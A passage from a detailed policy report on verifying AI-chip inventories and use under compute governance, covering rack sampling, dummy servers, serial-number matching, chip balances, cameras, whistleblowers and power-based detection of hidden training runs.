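Shavit also considers several companies that each contribute a few chips to a shared forbidden project, and proposes sampling all their chips as one fleet. A joint inventory would also help inspectors counting chips, because one company could lend racks to another for the day of a visit. The borrowed chips would have ECIDs from the lender's part of the inventory.

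### Dummy and substituted boards

The sampling formulas assume that inspectors recognise a false rack when they open it. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of identifying it as false. If a check exposes only half the dummies, inspectors must open twice as many racks, or about 590 instead of 296 in the 1% example. If the dummies always pass the check, opening more racks will not help.

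The US prosecution over smuggled Supermicro servers shows how weak a check of labels can be. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China* (2026) that smugglers placed thousands of non-working copies of servers in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. The smugglers allegedly reused some of the copies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attaching them to the copies and their boxes. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

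According to the indictment, the inspectors were also part of the problem. Avellar and Grunewald report that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that a company auditor missed another inspection while enjoying himself elsewhere, paid for by the firm under inspection. An inspectorate can reduce this risk by sending at least two people, changing the pairs often and paying their expenses itself.

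Avellar and Grunewald recommend physically testing whether equipment works and checking labels for damage. A power meter on the rack would expose an empty shell, since 64 seventh-generation TPUs, at about 950 watts each, draw around 61 kilowatts at full load, not counting the rest of the rack. But an operator could put heaters in the shells, so the inspectors also need to see the chips run a workload.

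One suitable test is to multiply two large matrices, A and B, that the inspectors choose on the spot. If each has 100,000 rows and columns, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A seventh-generation TPU needs less than half a second at its peak rate, while an ordinary server processor would need minutes. The inspectors can check the answer, C, on their own much slower computer by choosing a random list of numbers, x, and comparing A × (B × x) with C × x, which takes tens of thousands of times fewer operations. With an allowance for small rounding errors, this check would almost certainly reveal a wrong answer.

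The inspectors should give each of the 64 chips a different problem at the same time, so that one real chip cannot produce all the answers. They should also disconnect the rack from the network to prevent chips elsewhere from doing the work. They should time the answers with their own clock, so they do not need to trust the chips' own reports of their identity or speed.

This calculation would expose dead boards and much slower chips, but not a genuine TPU from another rack with a new sticker. To detect a relabeled chip, the inspectors need to compare its ECID with the inventory. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming the chip's identity with attestation. An audit without on-chip mechanisms would have to rely on ECIDs instead, and occasionally open a chip to check that its test port returns the number in its fuses.

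The IAEA uses a similar sequence of tests, with many quick measurements and only a few precise ones. Chip inspectors could count every rack in the sample, read ECIDs in fewer racks, run calculations in fewer still, and take a handful of chips to a laboratory. They should choose at random which racks get the harder tests, and only after the operator can no longer change the racks' contents.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a framework by Brundage and colleagues. The framework's highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits, attestation, destructive tests and continuous monitoring, but they say this level is not yet technically and organisationally feasible. An inspectorate could start routine visits now, but a system that can withstand determined deception needs more development.

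### Movement between visits

A visit shows where chips are on one day. An operator could move 10,000 TPUs to an undeclared hall the next morning and bring them back before the inspectors return. To catch this, inspectors must give less notice than the operator needs to put the chips back. If transporting and reconnecting the racks takes three days, inspectors who give 24 hours' notice would find chips missing, but a week's notice would give the operator time to return them all. The IAEA carries out some inspections without giving the state any notice.

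Surprise visits are more likely to catch long absences than short ones. If chips are missing for 90 days in a year, and any visit during that time would reveal it, inspectors would need nine visits on random days for a 90% chance of arriving while the chips were gone. For a 30-day absence, they would need 27. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that last several months, so an audit would need closer to nine visits, though even that would be expensive at 25 sites.

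Inspectors can visit several sites on the same day to stop an operator from showing them the same chips twice. This matters most when they rely on stickers, which the operator can change between sites. If they read ECIDs, the operator cannot easily pass off a rack from Ohio as one from Iowa, because the inventory would list its ECIDs under Ohio.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose testing whether chips are still present by choosing serial numbers at random and requiring the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, which would save inspectors the journey. But a lorry can travel more than 1,000 kilometres in a day, so a chip might have come from an undeclared hall in the same country. The method suits export controls, where the main concern is whether a chip has left the country. In an audit of an operator's buildings, it would show that the operator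 still has the chip, but not that the chip was in the declared rack.

### Repairs and seals

Some chips have to move for ordinary reasons, such as failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1 million chips would have about 4,500 replacements a year. TPUs may fail more or less often, since the study covered a different kind of chip in a single centre.

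Even these 4,500 chips could be a problem, because an operator that falsely reported working chips as broken could collect enough to worry Baker and colleagues in little more than a year. Each repair record should therefore include the ECIDs of the old and new chips, and the operator should keep the old chip until an inspector has tested it. The operator could also use broken boards to deceive inspectors, because they look genuine and need only a new sticker to pass a visual check.

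Repairs also cause innocent differences. If the operator takes a week to update its inventory, about 87 chips in the fleet will be wrongly listed at any time. A complete check of 296 racks would find one or two of them on average. Inspectors should compare each difference with the repair log before treating it as a violation. If they cannot explain it, they can draw another sample from the same hall, as the IAEA does when it finds a defective item.

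Seals make it easier to see whether anything has changed since the last visit. For the IAEA, checking a seal is a yes-or-no test for signs of tampering. A seal is useful on a crate of stored chips that nobody should open for months, but much less practical on a working rack. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, about a quarter of 64-chip racks would need at least one replacement within a year, and technicians would also have to open racks to repair cables, pumps and power supplies.

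If inspectors sealed the racks anyway, they would have to let technicians break the seals in view of a camera and attach new ones. Baker and colleagues consider a stronger barrier, a tamper-proof enclosure around each server, but list it among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

### Cameras and doors

Watching the doors and aisles is more practical in a working data centre. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras inside and jointly monitor every exit through which chips could leave. They cite the continuous monitoring rules in the START nuclear arms treaty. If the 4,500 annual repairs were spread evenly over 25 sites, each site would have one replacement about every two days, few enough for inspectors to check each one. Inspectors would need to attend in person when an operator replaced a whole hall of old TPUs.

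The IAEA uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald describe how such cameras might work in data centres. Each camera would be in view of another, which would record anyone who covered or moved it. A cryptographic certificate in each camera would help prove which device had made a recording. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement across a boundary, so that an intruder would have to deceive two kinds of sensor.

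Generated video is a growing threat to remote inspections, because an operator could use it to make an empty hall look full. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using encrypted video that the inspectors control and making unexpected requests of staff, such as asking them to hold up a code or open a particular rack. They rate remote video as less effective than a visit. IAEA-grade cameras are not on general sale, and they could not confirm that the best commercial alternative they found records its location and time in the video. If a camera fails, the inspectors have to count the hall again, because they don't know what happened there during the failure.

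### Checks during construction

Cameras at the known exits will miss chips that leave through an exit the auditors don't know about. The IAEA compares a new nuclear facility, once built, with the state's description of its design. It repeats this check during the facility's life and keeps the right to do so until it has confirmed that the facility is decommissioned.

Inspectors could start work at a new data centre while the walls and floors are still open. They could follow power cables and cooling pipes to check that none lead to an undeclared room, and choose camera positions that cover every aisle and loading door. They could also count the places for racks. A building with room and power for 1,500 racks of 64 chips each could run at most 96,000 chips in them, regardless of the operator's later inventory. On later visits, inspectors would have to check for alterations, including denser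 racks. In an existing building, they would have to compare the outside dimensions with the rooms inside and trace whatever cables and pipes they could reach.

### Chips missing from the inventory

Inspectors who sample racks from a declared inventory can find missing chips but not undeclared ones, however many racks they open. To find some undeclared chips, they can also choose random places on the building's floor plan, open whatever rack is there and check whether it is on the inventory. This would expose an extra row of TPUs in a declared hall, but not chips in buildings that the inspectors don't know about or aren't allowed to enter.

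Nuclear inspectors have faced the same limit. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it then relied on routine checks of facilities. The agency later began to plan inspections around a wide range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities, rather than just its facilities.

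## Reconciling the records and searching for missing chips

To find chips that an operator left off its inventory, an inspector has to start from the number that suppliers made for the operator and subtract all those the operator can account for:

unaccounted-for chips = chips produced for the operator − chips on declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips scrapped − chips transferred to others

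Nuclear inspectors make the same calculation for uranium and plutonium. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, this accounting is the IAEA's basic method of verification, and seals and cameras complement it.

The balance works because the production figure comes from the suppliers, while most of the other figures come from the operator. If the operator leaves 10,000 chips off its declaration, the production total stays the same, so the gap between the two totals grows by 10,000. The inspector can detect this without knowing where the chips are or whether anyone has switched them on. A satellite image or a tip from an employee may lead the inspector to some omitted chips, but only the balance can reveal an omission anywhere in the fleet.

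The first balance has to cover every chip that could still be working, which for TPUs means going back several years. Later balances are easier because they only have to cover changes since the last inspection. In the nuclear formula in the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, inspectors take the stock at the previous inspection, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the current stock.

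### How many chips could go missing unnoticed

The figures in the balance are partly estimates, so some gap will appear even if the operator is honest. The example below uses invented numbers, but its production total is close to the estimated number of TPUs Google received in 2024 and 2025. The standard error is the typical size of the error in each figure.

| Entry | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
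| Produced for the operator | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |
| On declared sites, in transit or in storage | 3,700,000 | 40,000 |
| Scrapped or transferred | 220,000 | 40,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 80,000 | 98,000 |

The production error is 2% of the total, which is plausible if the inspector has to estimate yields. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the gap is √(80,000² + 40,000² + 40,000²), or about 98,000. An honest operator would have a gap of at least 80,000 about one time in five, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that anything is missing.

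The inspector has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5% of honest operators, the threshold has to be 1.645 × 98,000, or about 161,000 chips. But if exactly 161,000 chips were missing, errors would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, twice that many chips, about 322,000, would have to be missing.

| Chips really missing | Chance of an alarm |
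|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 27% |
| 161,000 | 50% |
| 322,000 | 95% |

That is a very large number of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that an average TPU in Google's fleet has slightly less computing power than an H100, so 322,000 of them would be equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier AI development was near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, one of the largest AI clusters, had an estimated 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of that year. An operator could hide a seventh as many chips as New Carlisle had and still have a 73% chance of avoiding an alarm.

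Far fewer hidden chips could matter. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and they calculate that 10,000 H100s could perform that many in a little over a day. In the example, hiding 10,000 chips barely changes the chance of an alarm.

Better production records would be of limited help. Even if the inspector knew the production total exactly, errors in the inventory and disposals would leave a detection limit of about 186,000 chips. If the percentage errors stay the same, the limit doubles when the fleet doubles. Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble at plants that process large amounts of plutonium, where a small percentage error can be a dangerous quantity. Marvin Miller of MIT argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at such plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production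 in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

### Matching individual chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because each one can have its own number. The Department of Energy distinguishes between material handled in bulk, where measurement errors make some gap between the records and the stock normal, and separate items, where any gap needs investigating because there should be none. An inspector who estimates the number of chips from wafers and yields is treating them like a bulk material. To treat them as items, the inspector needs the packaging plant's list of ECIDs for every finished accelerator and the operator's list of ECIDs for every chip it holds, has scrapped or has transferred.

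Suppose the plant lists 4,000,000 accelerators and the operator lists 3,990,000. A computer matches 3,988,000 entries, leaving 12,000 unmatched on the plant's list and 2,000 on the operator's. The operator's 2,000 are probably typing or reading errors, especially if each differs by a digit or two from an unmatched entry on the plant's list. If so, the operator has failed to account for 10,000 real accelerators. The balance based on estimates would almost certainly have missed a gap of this size.

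The inspector also learns which chips are missing. If most of them left the packaging plant in the same three weeks, they may have travelled in the same deliveries, and the inspector can ask the carrier where it took them. Matching also exposes errors that cancel out in a total. If an operator omitted 5,000 real chips and invented 5,000 others, its total would be right, but the chips in both groups would be unmatched.

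Matching the two lists would expose the 10,000 hidden chips if a dishonest operator left them out, so the operator could instead list them as if they were in declared racks. The lists would then agree, but inspectors visiting the racks could find them empty or full of other chips.

An operator hiding chips would be safer claiming that it had scrapped or sold them, so inspectors also have to test the scrap and check the chips' ECIDs against buyers' own lists.

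Matching cannot reveal lots that a plant kept off its list, and for older chips the plant may no longer have a complete list. The inspector would then need a separate balance for the older chips, based on estimates. If one million chips had no list and the percentage errors were the same as before, the detection limit for that group would be about 81,000 chips. The limit would fall further as the old chips wore out.

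### When one company supplies all the figures

The standard error of 98,000 holds only if the errors are independent. If the inspector cannot get records from suppliers and takes the production total from the operator's purchasing system, the same omission may affect both the production total and the inventory total. Suppose a secret project has 300,000 chips that appear in neither the purchasing system nor the inventory. Both totals are 300,000 too low, so the gap between them does not change, and the chance of an alarm is still 5%. The inspector might even take the close agreement between the totals as evidence that the records were unusually accurate.

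Collecting more estimates does not help much if they share a source. The average of four independent production estimates, each with a standard error of 80,000, would have a standard error of 40,000. But if four analysts all relied on the same remarks by Broadcom's managers, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8, and the standard error of the average would be about 74,000.

Shared errors can also add up instead of cancelling. If a fault in the operator's software skewed the inventory and disposal records in the same direction, their combined standard error could be 80,000 instead of about 57,000, which would raise the detection limit from 322,000 chips to about 372,000.

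Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide chip balance uses Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, the data list 1.12 million under China and 3.36 million under a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They call the units chips, but their total almost equals Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different.

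They treat the remaining million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This reasoning does not work for in-house chips. Epoch AI assigned every TPU made through 2025 to Google, so all of them would count as traced even if Google had put 200,000 in a secret building.

### Explaining the gap

Many gaps will have ordinary explanations. At 2 million TPUs a year, a packaging plant that closed its books two weeks later than the operator would create a gap of about 77,000 chips. The inspector should first ask both companies about dates, duplicate entries, returned boards and recent transfers, and then recount the chips in the halls and warehouses where the records disagree.

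Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspector could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demand that some computing clusters be paused temporarily, or impose partial penalties. It makes sense to start gently because false alarms will happen. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a regulator that audited ten honest operators would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

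But hidden chips could be training a model while the inspector waits for answers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore measures the time for resolving concerns in hours and days. Inspectors may be able to query a list of serial numbers in that time, but they could hardly recount the chips in warehouses in several countries.

The inspector also has to check the operator's explanation. The operator might say that the missing chips are in storage because its new hall is late. Satellite images could show whether the hall exists and how far construction has got. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company announcements for the Khazna data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. If the hall is late, the inspector can go to the warehouse and count the chips.

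If the explanation fails, the inspector has to look for undeclared sites. Unusually high electricity use may lead to one, as may delivery addresses for switches, transformers or cooling units. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting even aluminium smelters, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre.

### Where missing chips could be

The missing chips may be in a building the inspector already knows. An operator could declare one leased hall and rent the hall next door through a subsidiary. The landlord would have a lease for each hall, and perhaps a separate electricity meter, so the inspector should ask the landlord for a list of all tenants and the power each has reserved. Other tenants may object, and some may do sensitive work. Lawfare reports that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centres, and warns that one tenant could plant a spying device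 near another's equipment. An inspector who wanted to inspect every hall would raise similar fears.

Chips could also be abroad. A balance that covers only one country has to count every export as a transfer, and a domestic regulator may have no right to check whether the chips arrived. If a company has data centres on several continents, it is better to calculate one worldwide balance and compare it with the chips found in each country. Otherwise the company could tell one government that a batch was in another country, and tell the other government that the batch had never arrived. If a host country refuses access, the inspector should list the chips there separately as declared but unchecked, rather than as missing or confirmed.

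Auditors cannot use meters or thermal images to find idle chips in a warehouse, but the balance and a list of serial numbers both include these chips in the same way as working ones. Insurance papers, removal firms and guards may help auditors find the warehouse's address.

Running chips are easier to find, but only in large groups. For satellite searches, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on results from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. They estimate that 10 megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which would normally need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container.

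These limits apply to data centres that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They admit that their 10,000 figure depends on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Several small clusters can work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that splits 100,000 H100s evenly across 20 data centres. They argue that a state trying to evade a treaty could afford this even if it cost 30% more than training in one place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one, so inspectors will have to cover small data centres too.

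The size of the smallest cluster an audit must catch depends on the registration rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposal by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Seven seventh-generation TPUs would exceed that limit. Satellites could not find so few chips, and matching serial numbers would be the only realistic way to notice that they were missing from a declaration.

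### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence and chain-of-custody checks, in which inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to destruction. They treat satellite images, suppliers' records, public information and inspections of suspected sites as supplements. For example, a state could build a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies that know how, whose employees could disclose it.

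Scher and colleagues rate similar methods by cluster size. The table gives their ratings for international inspectors, with cluster sizes in H100-equivalents. A dash means they do not count on the method at that size.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – |
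| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | – | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgments, not test results. For a government searching its own country, the same team reverses two of them, rating interviews very useful at these sizes and whistleblowers only somewhat useful. This is probably because a government can question many people directly, while foreign inspectors depend more on volunteers.

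The value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret. If each of 50 people independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten people, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues note that developing a leading AI model has typically involved hundreds of people, with 287 contributors named for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But running a warehouse full of chips takes far fewer people, and an operator could choose ones it trusted. AI systems that automate engineering work may reduce the number further.

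An employee also has to recognise that something is wrong. A technician who repairs TPUs in a hall may not know that the company left it off its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims, so that the technician could check whether they include the hall. They also suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. The meetings would make it harder for a state to stop people from talking, but they need the operator's cooperation.

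Interviewees can also reveal a secret by accident. An inspector might separately ask a logistics manager, a driver and a warehouse worker where the March deliveries went. If their answers differed, the inspector would have reason to check the delivery papers again. However, people can rehearse a false story, and innocent people can forget dates. Baker and colleagues consider whether better lie detection could help but do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

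National intelligence agencies can investigate without the operator's permission. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), they could intercept communications, check financial records for chip rentals or hiring, and speak to researchers and people close to them. But secret AI research may be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and its other inputs have little physical presence.

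A government may also refuse to explain how it got its information, and other countries may suspect it of inventing the evidence. An inspectorate should therefore use intelligence mainly to decide where to look. If an agency names a building, inspectors can go there and read the chips' serial numbers, which other governments can then check against the factory's list.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

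An inspectorate with limited staff has to divide its effort between tracking chips and looking for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips when rival states are checking each other.

Scher and Thiergart argue that small data centres are too hard to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 US homes use. Hundreds of data centres already have more than that, and a state could also use unusual power sources, such as naval reactors. Finding small data centres gets harder as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

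Scher and Thiergart also argue that searching for data centres would turn up too many that don't hold AI chips. In 2024, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. Some data centres contain classified government networks, and inspectors would have to negotiate access to them only to find no AI chips.

The remaining argument is that few factories make advanced chips. This is especially relevant to in-house accelerators, since TSMC makes almost all of Google's TPUs, even though they may end up in dozens of buildings.

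The case for tracking chips is strong if the inspector has complete lists of serial numbers, but much weaker if the inspector has only estimates. In the example with a detection limit of 322,000 chips, a satellite search would be better at finding a single unconcealed site with 20,000 H100s. The chip balance would still be better at detecting stored chips, but only if a very large number were missing.

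Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to monitor data-centre construction as well as chips, and they think monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic regulation. For in-house chips, this depends on whether the regulator is worried about a large undeclared campus or a few thousand accelerators in a rented hall. The regulator can probably find the campus from planning and electricity records, but to find the rented hall it would need the chips' serial numbers or an informant.

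## Checking what the chips are used for from outside the chip

After finding and counting the chips in a hall, an inspector still has to work out what they have been computing. Software on the machines could report this directly, but for in-house chips the operator controls that software. The inspector therefore has to infer the work from data on electricity use and network traffic, or check the operator's records against that data.

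### What a rule could restrict

How much the inspector needs to know depends on the rule.

| Restriction | Example | What the inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | A site may run finished models (inference) but not train new ones | Whether the chips did training or inference |
| Amount of computing | No training run may exceed 10²⁴ operations | The size of each run, and that there were no others |
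| Model | Only approved models may run | Which model produced each output |
| Customer | A certain company may not rent the chips | Who ordered and received the work |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, and its division between training and inference, among what inspectors could verify now or in the near future. But the line between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers use the scored attempts to improve it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that making these attempts is inference and uses a large part of the computing. A hall that only runs inference could therefore be doing most of the computing for training a new model, and the rule has to state whether that counts as training.

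Rules about models and customers need much more detailed evidence. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects totals such as the number of training operations to help little in enforcing a list of approved models or a ban on certain uses. An inspector might correctly conclude that a data hall ran only inference and still not know whether the model was approved.

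### Compute accounting with chip-hours

For rules about the amount of computing, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The inspector estimates how much computing a site did and checks whether the declared workloads account for nearly all of it. If they do, the site had no room for a large hidden project. This uses the same logic as comparing produced and declared chips, but counts chip-hours or operations instead.

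The simplest version uses chip-hours. The inspector counts the hours during which chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the units that supply power to each server, and protects the meters with seals and cameras. The inspector then calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

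MFU is the share of a chip's peak rate that the model's necessary operations use. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they train a declared model for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. At an MFU of 40%, the chips perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The inspector can check the number of operations but does not know the MFU. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high value, so that an operator cannot gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than the inspector expects. If the inspector assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for 173 million chip-hours, or 80% of the total. The remaining 43 million chip-hours equal 20,000 chips running for all 90 days. At 50% MFU, they could have performed another 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

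The operator in this example is honest, and the gap of 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations comes entirely from the inspector's assumption. A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so this many operations would train a model with 800 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. That is about twice the computing that Meta used in 2024 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, and 78 times the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

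| True MFU, if the inspector assumes 50% | Chip-hours explained | Operations the rest could have performed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 80% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 90% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 49% | 98% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |

To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations at this site, the inspector would have to know the MFU to within about 0.13 percentage points, which is unrealistic. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day during Llama 3's training. At 40% MFU, that variation alone is 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

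Assuming a lower MFU would stop the false alarms but make cheating easier. If the inspector assumed 40% and the operator's engineers secretly reached 50%, the declared model would need only 80% of the chip-hours the inspector expected. The operator could use the other 20% for a hidden run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the inspector would see no discrepancy.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best MFU that companies achieve on similar work and helping inefficient operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. This is plausible for training, where an MFU of around 50% is already common. It is harder for inference, because an operator may deliberately leave chips partly idle to answer users quickly. Across all work and hardware, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

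In-house chips add another uncertainty because the operator under audit supplies the peak rate used in the formula. If the operator understated it by a fifth, the declared work in the example would appear to explain 100% of the chip-hours instead of 80%. The inspector could time a calculation on a few chips, but the operator might slow them down for the test. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or taking some apart and scanning their circuits.

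### Estimating operations from power

A second method avoids the assumption about MFU by estimating the operations that the chips actually performed. Power readings can help to count a site's chips, but here the inspector knows the number of chips and wants to know how hard they worked:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P is the chips' power in watts at time t, and E is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. The inspector compares this total with the declared work:

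operations explained = declared model operations × HFU ÷ MFU

HFU, or hardware FLOP utilisation, counts every operation a chip performs, while MFU counts only those the model needs. The two differ in training because chips sometimes recalculate an intermediate result when that is faster than fetching it from memory.

If the 100,000 chips in the example drew 900 watts each on average, they would use about 7 × 10¹⁴ joules over 90 days. At 5.3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, they would perform 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the HFU was 48% and the MFU 40%, the declared model would account for all of them, since 3.1 × 10²⁶ × 1.2 is also 3.7 × 10²⁶. But a 10% error in the energy efficiency would leave 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in doubt, about as many as it took to train Llama 3.1.

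Such an error is quite likely because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and how much data the chip moves to and from memory. Raising the clock speed, for example, increases power faster than it increases the rate of computing. Baker and colleagues therefore think a power reading might give the inspector only a list of possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were serving users.

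The ratio of HFU to MFU is a bigger problem. The cautious assumption is that the two are equal, since an operator could otherwise pass off hidden work as recalculation. But under that assumption, an honest operator in the example could explain only 83% of its operations. A rule could cap the ratio, but banning recalculation altogether would make training considerably less efficient. The two values are normally equal in inference, so this method suits inference better than training.

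Power meters on individual chips would give the smallest errors, but installing them might require a new server design. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole building, but the inspector then has to subtract the power used by cooling, other processors and network switches.

### Recognising work by its pattern

Baker and colleagues' third method counts the chip-hours during which the power or network traffic followed the pattern, or signature, of a declared workload:

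chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected signature

Auditors could identify the kind of work from its signature without estimating efficiency, but only if different kinds of work have recognisably different signatures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that large training runs might stand out because they use many accelerators, keep them running steadily near their peak rate and have characteristic patterns of communication between chips. In 2026, researchers began testing how well power use alone could reveal training.

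For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. A classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters.

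Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways. A classifier trained on three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time in all but one case. The exception mixed inference with brief updates to a small part of the model, and the classifier detected it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy on nine models of Nvidia GPU. It used power, temperature and memory readings that the chips report about themselves once a second, so an audit without on-chip mechanisms could not copy the method. The classifier mislabeled about 3% of other workloads as training. In a fleet with no hidden training that ran 10,000 inference jobs a day, that would mean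 about 300 false alarms a day. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguised workloads that were hardest to classify.

Their results also show how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the hardware it was trained on. Classifiers trained on one data-centre GPU were generally more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on consumer GPUs often scored below 50% on data-centre models, although Nvidia designed both. A TPU differs more from any Nvidia chip than Nvidia's consumer and data-centre GPUs differ from each other.

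### Learning the permitted work instead

An inspector can record the permitted work and treat anything else as suspicious, which avoids the need to collect examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 that ran a small language model. He recorded the current while the chip generated text, read prompts or sat idle, and built a monitor by fitting a model to those recordings. On a separate day he hid 188 episodes of training among the inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

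Even one false alarm could be too many when scaled to a whole fleet. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. But one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and an inspector looking for large training runs could choose to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together.

The bigger weakness is the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Training in the recording was much harder to notice. The alarm threshold was based on 340 five-second windows of the recording, and adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a simple test with known training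 would not have revealed the problem.

The inspector therefore has to control what a chip runs during the recording. The inspector could do this by recording the reference on their own chips. That is easy with Nvidia GPUs, but much harder with TPUs and Trainium chips, which few or no outsiders can buy. For those chips, an inspector might have to take some from the operator's racks and run them where the operator cannot reach them.

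### One meter for a whole site

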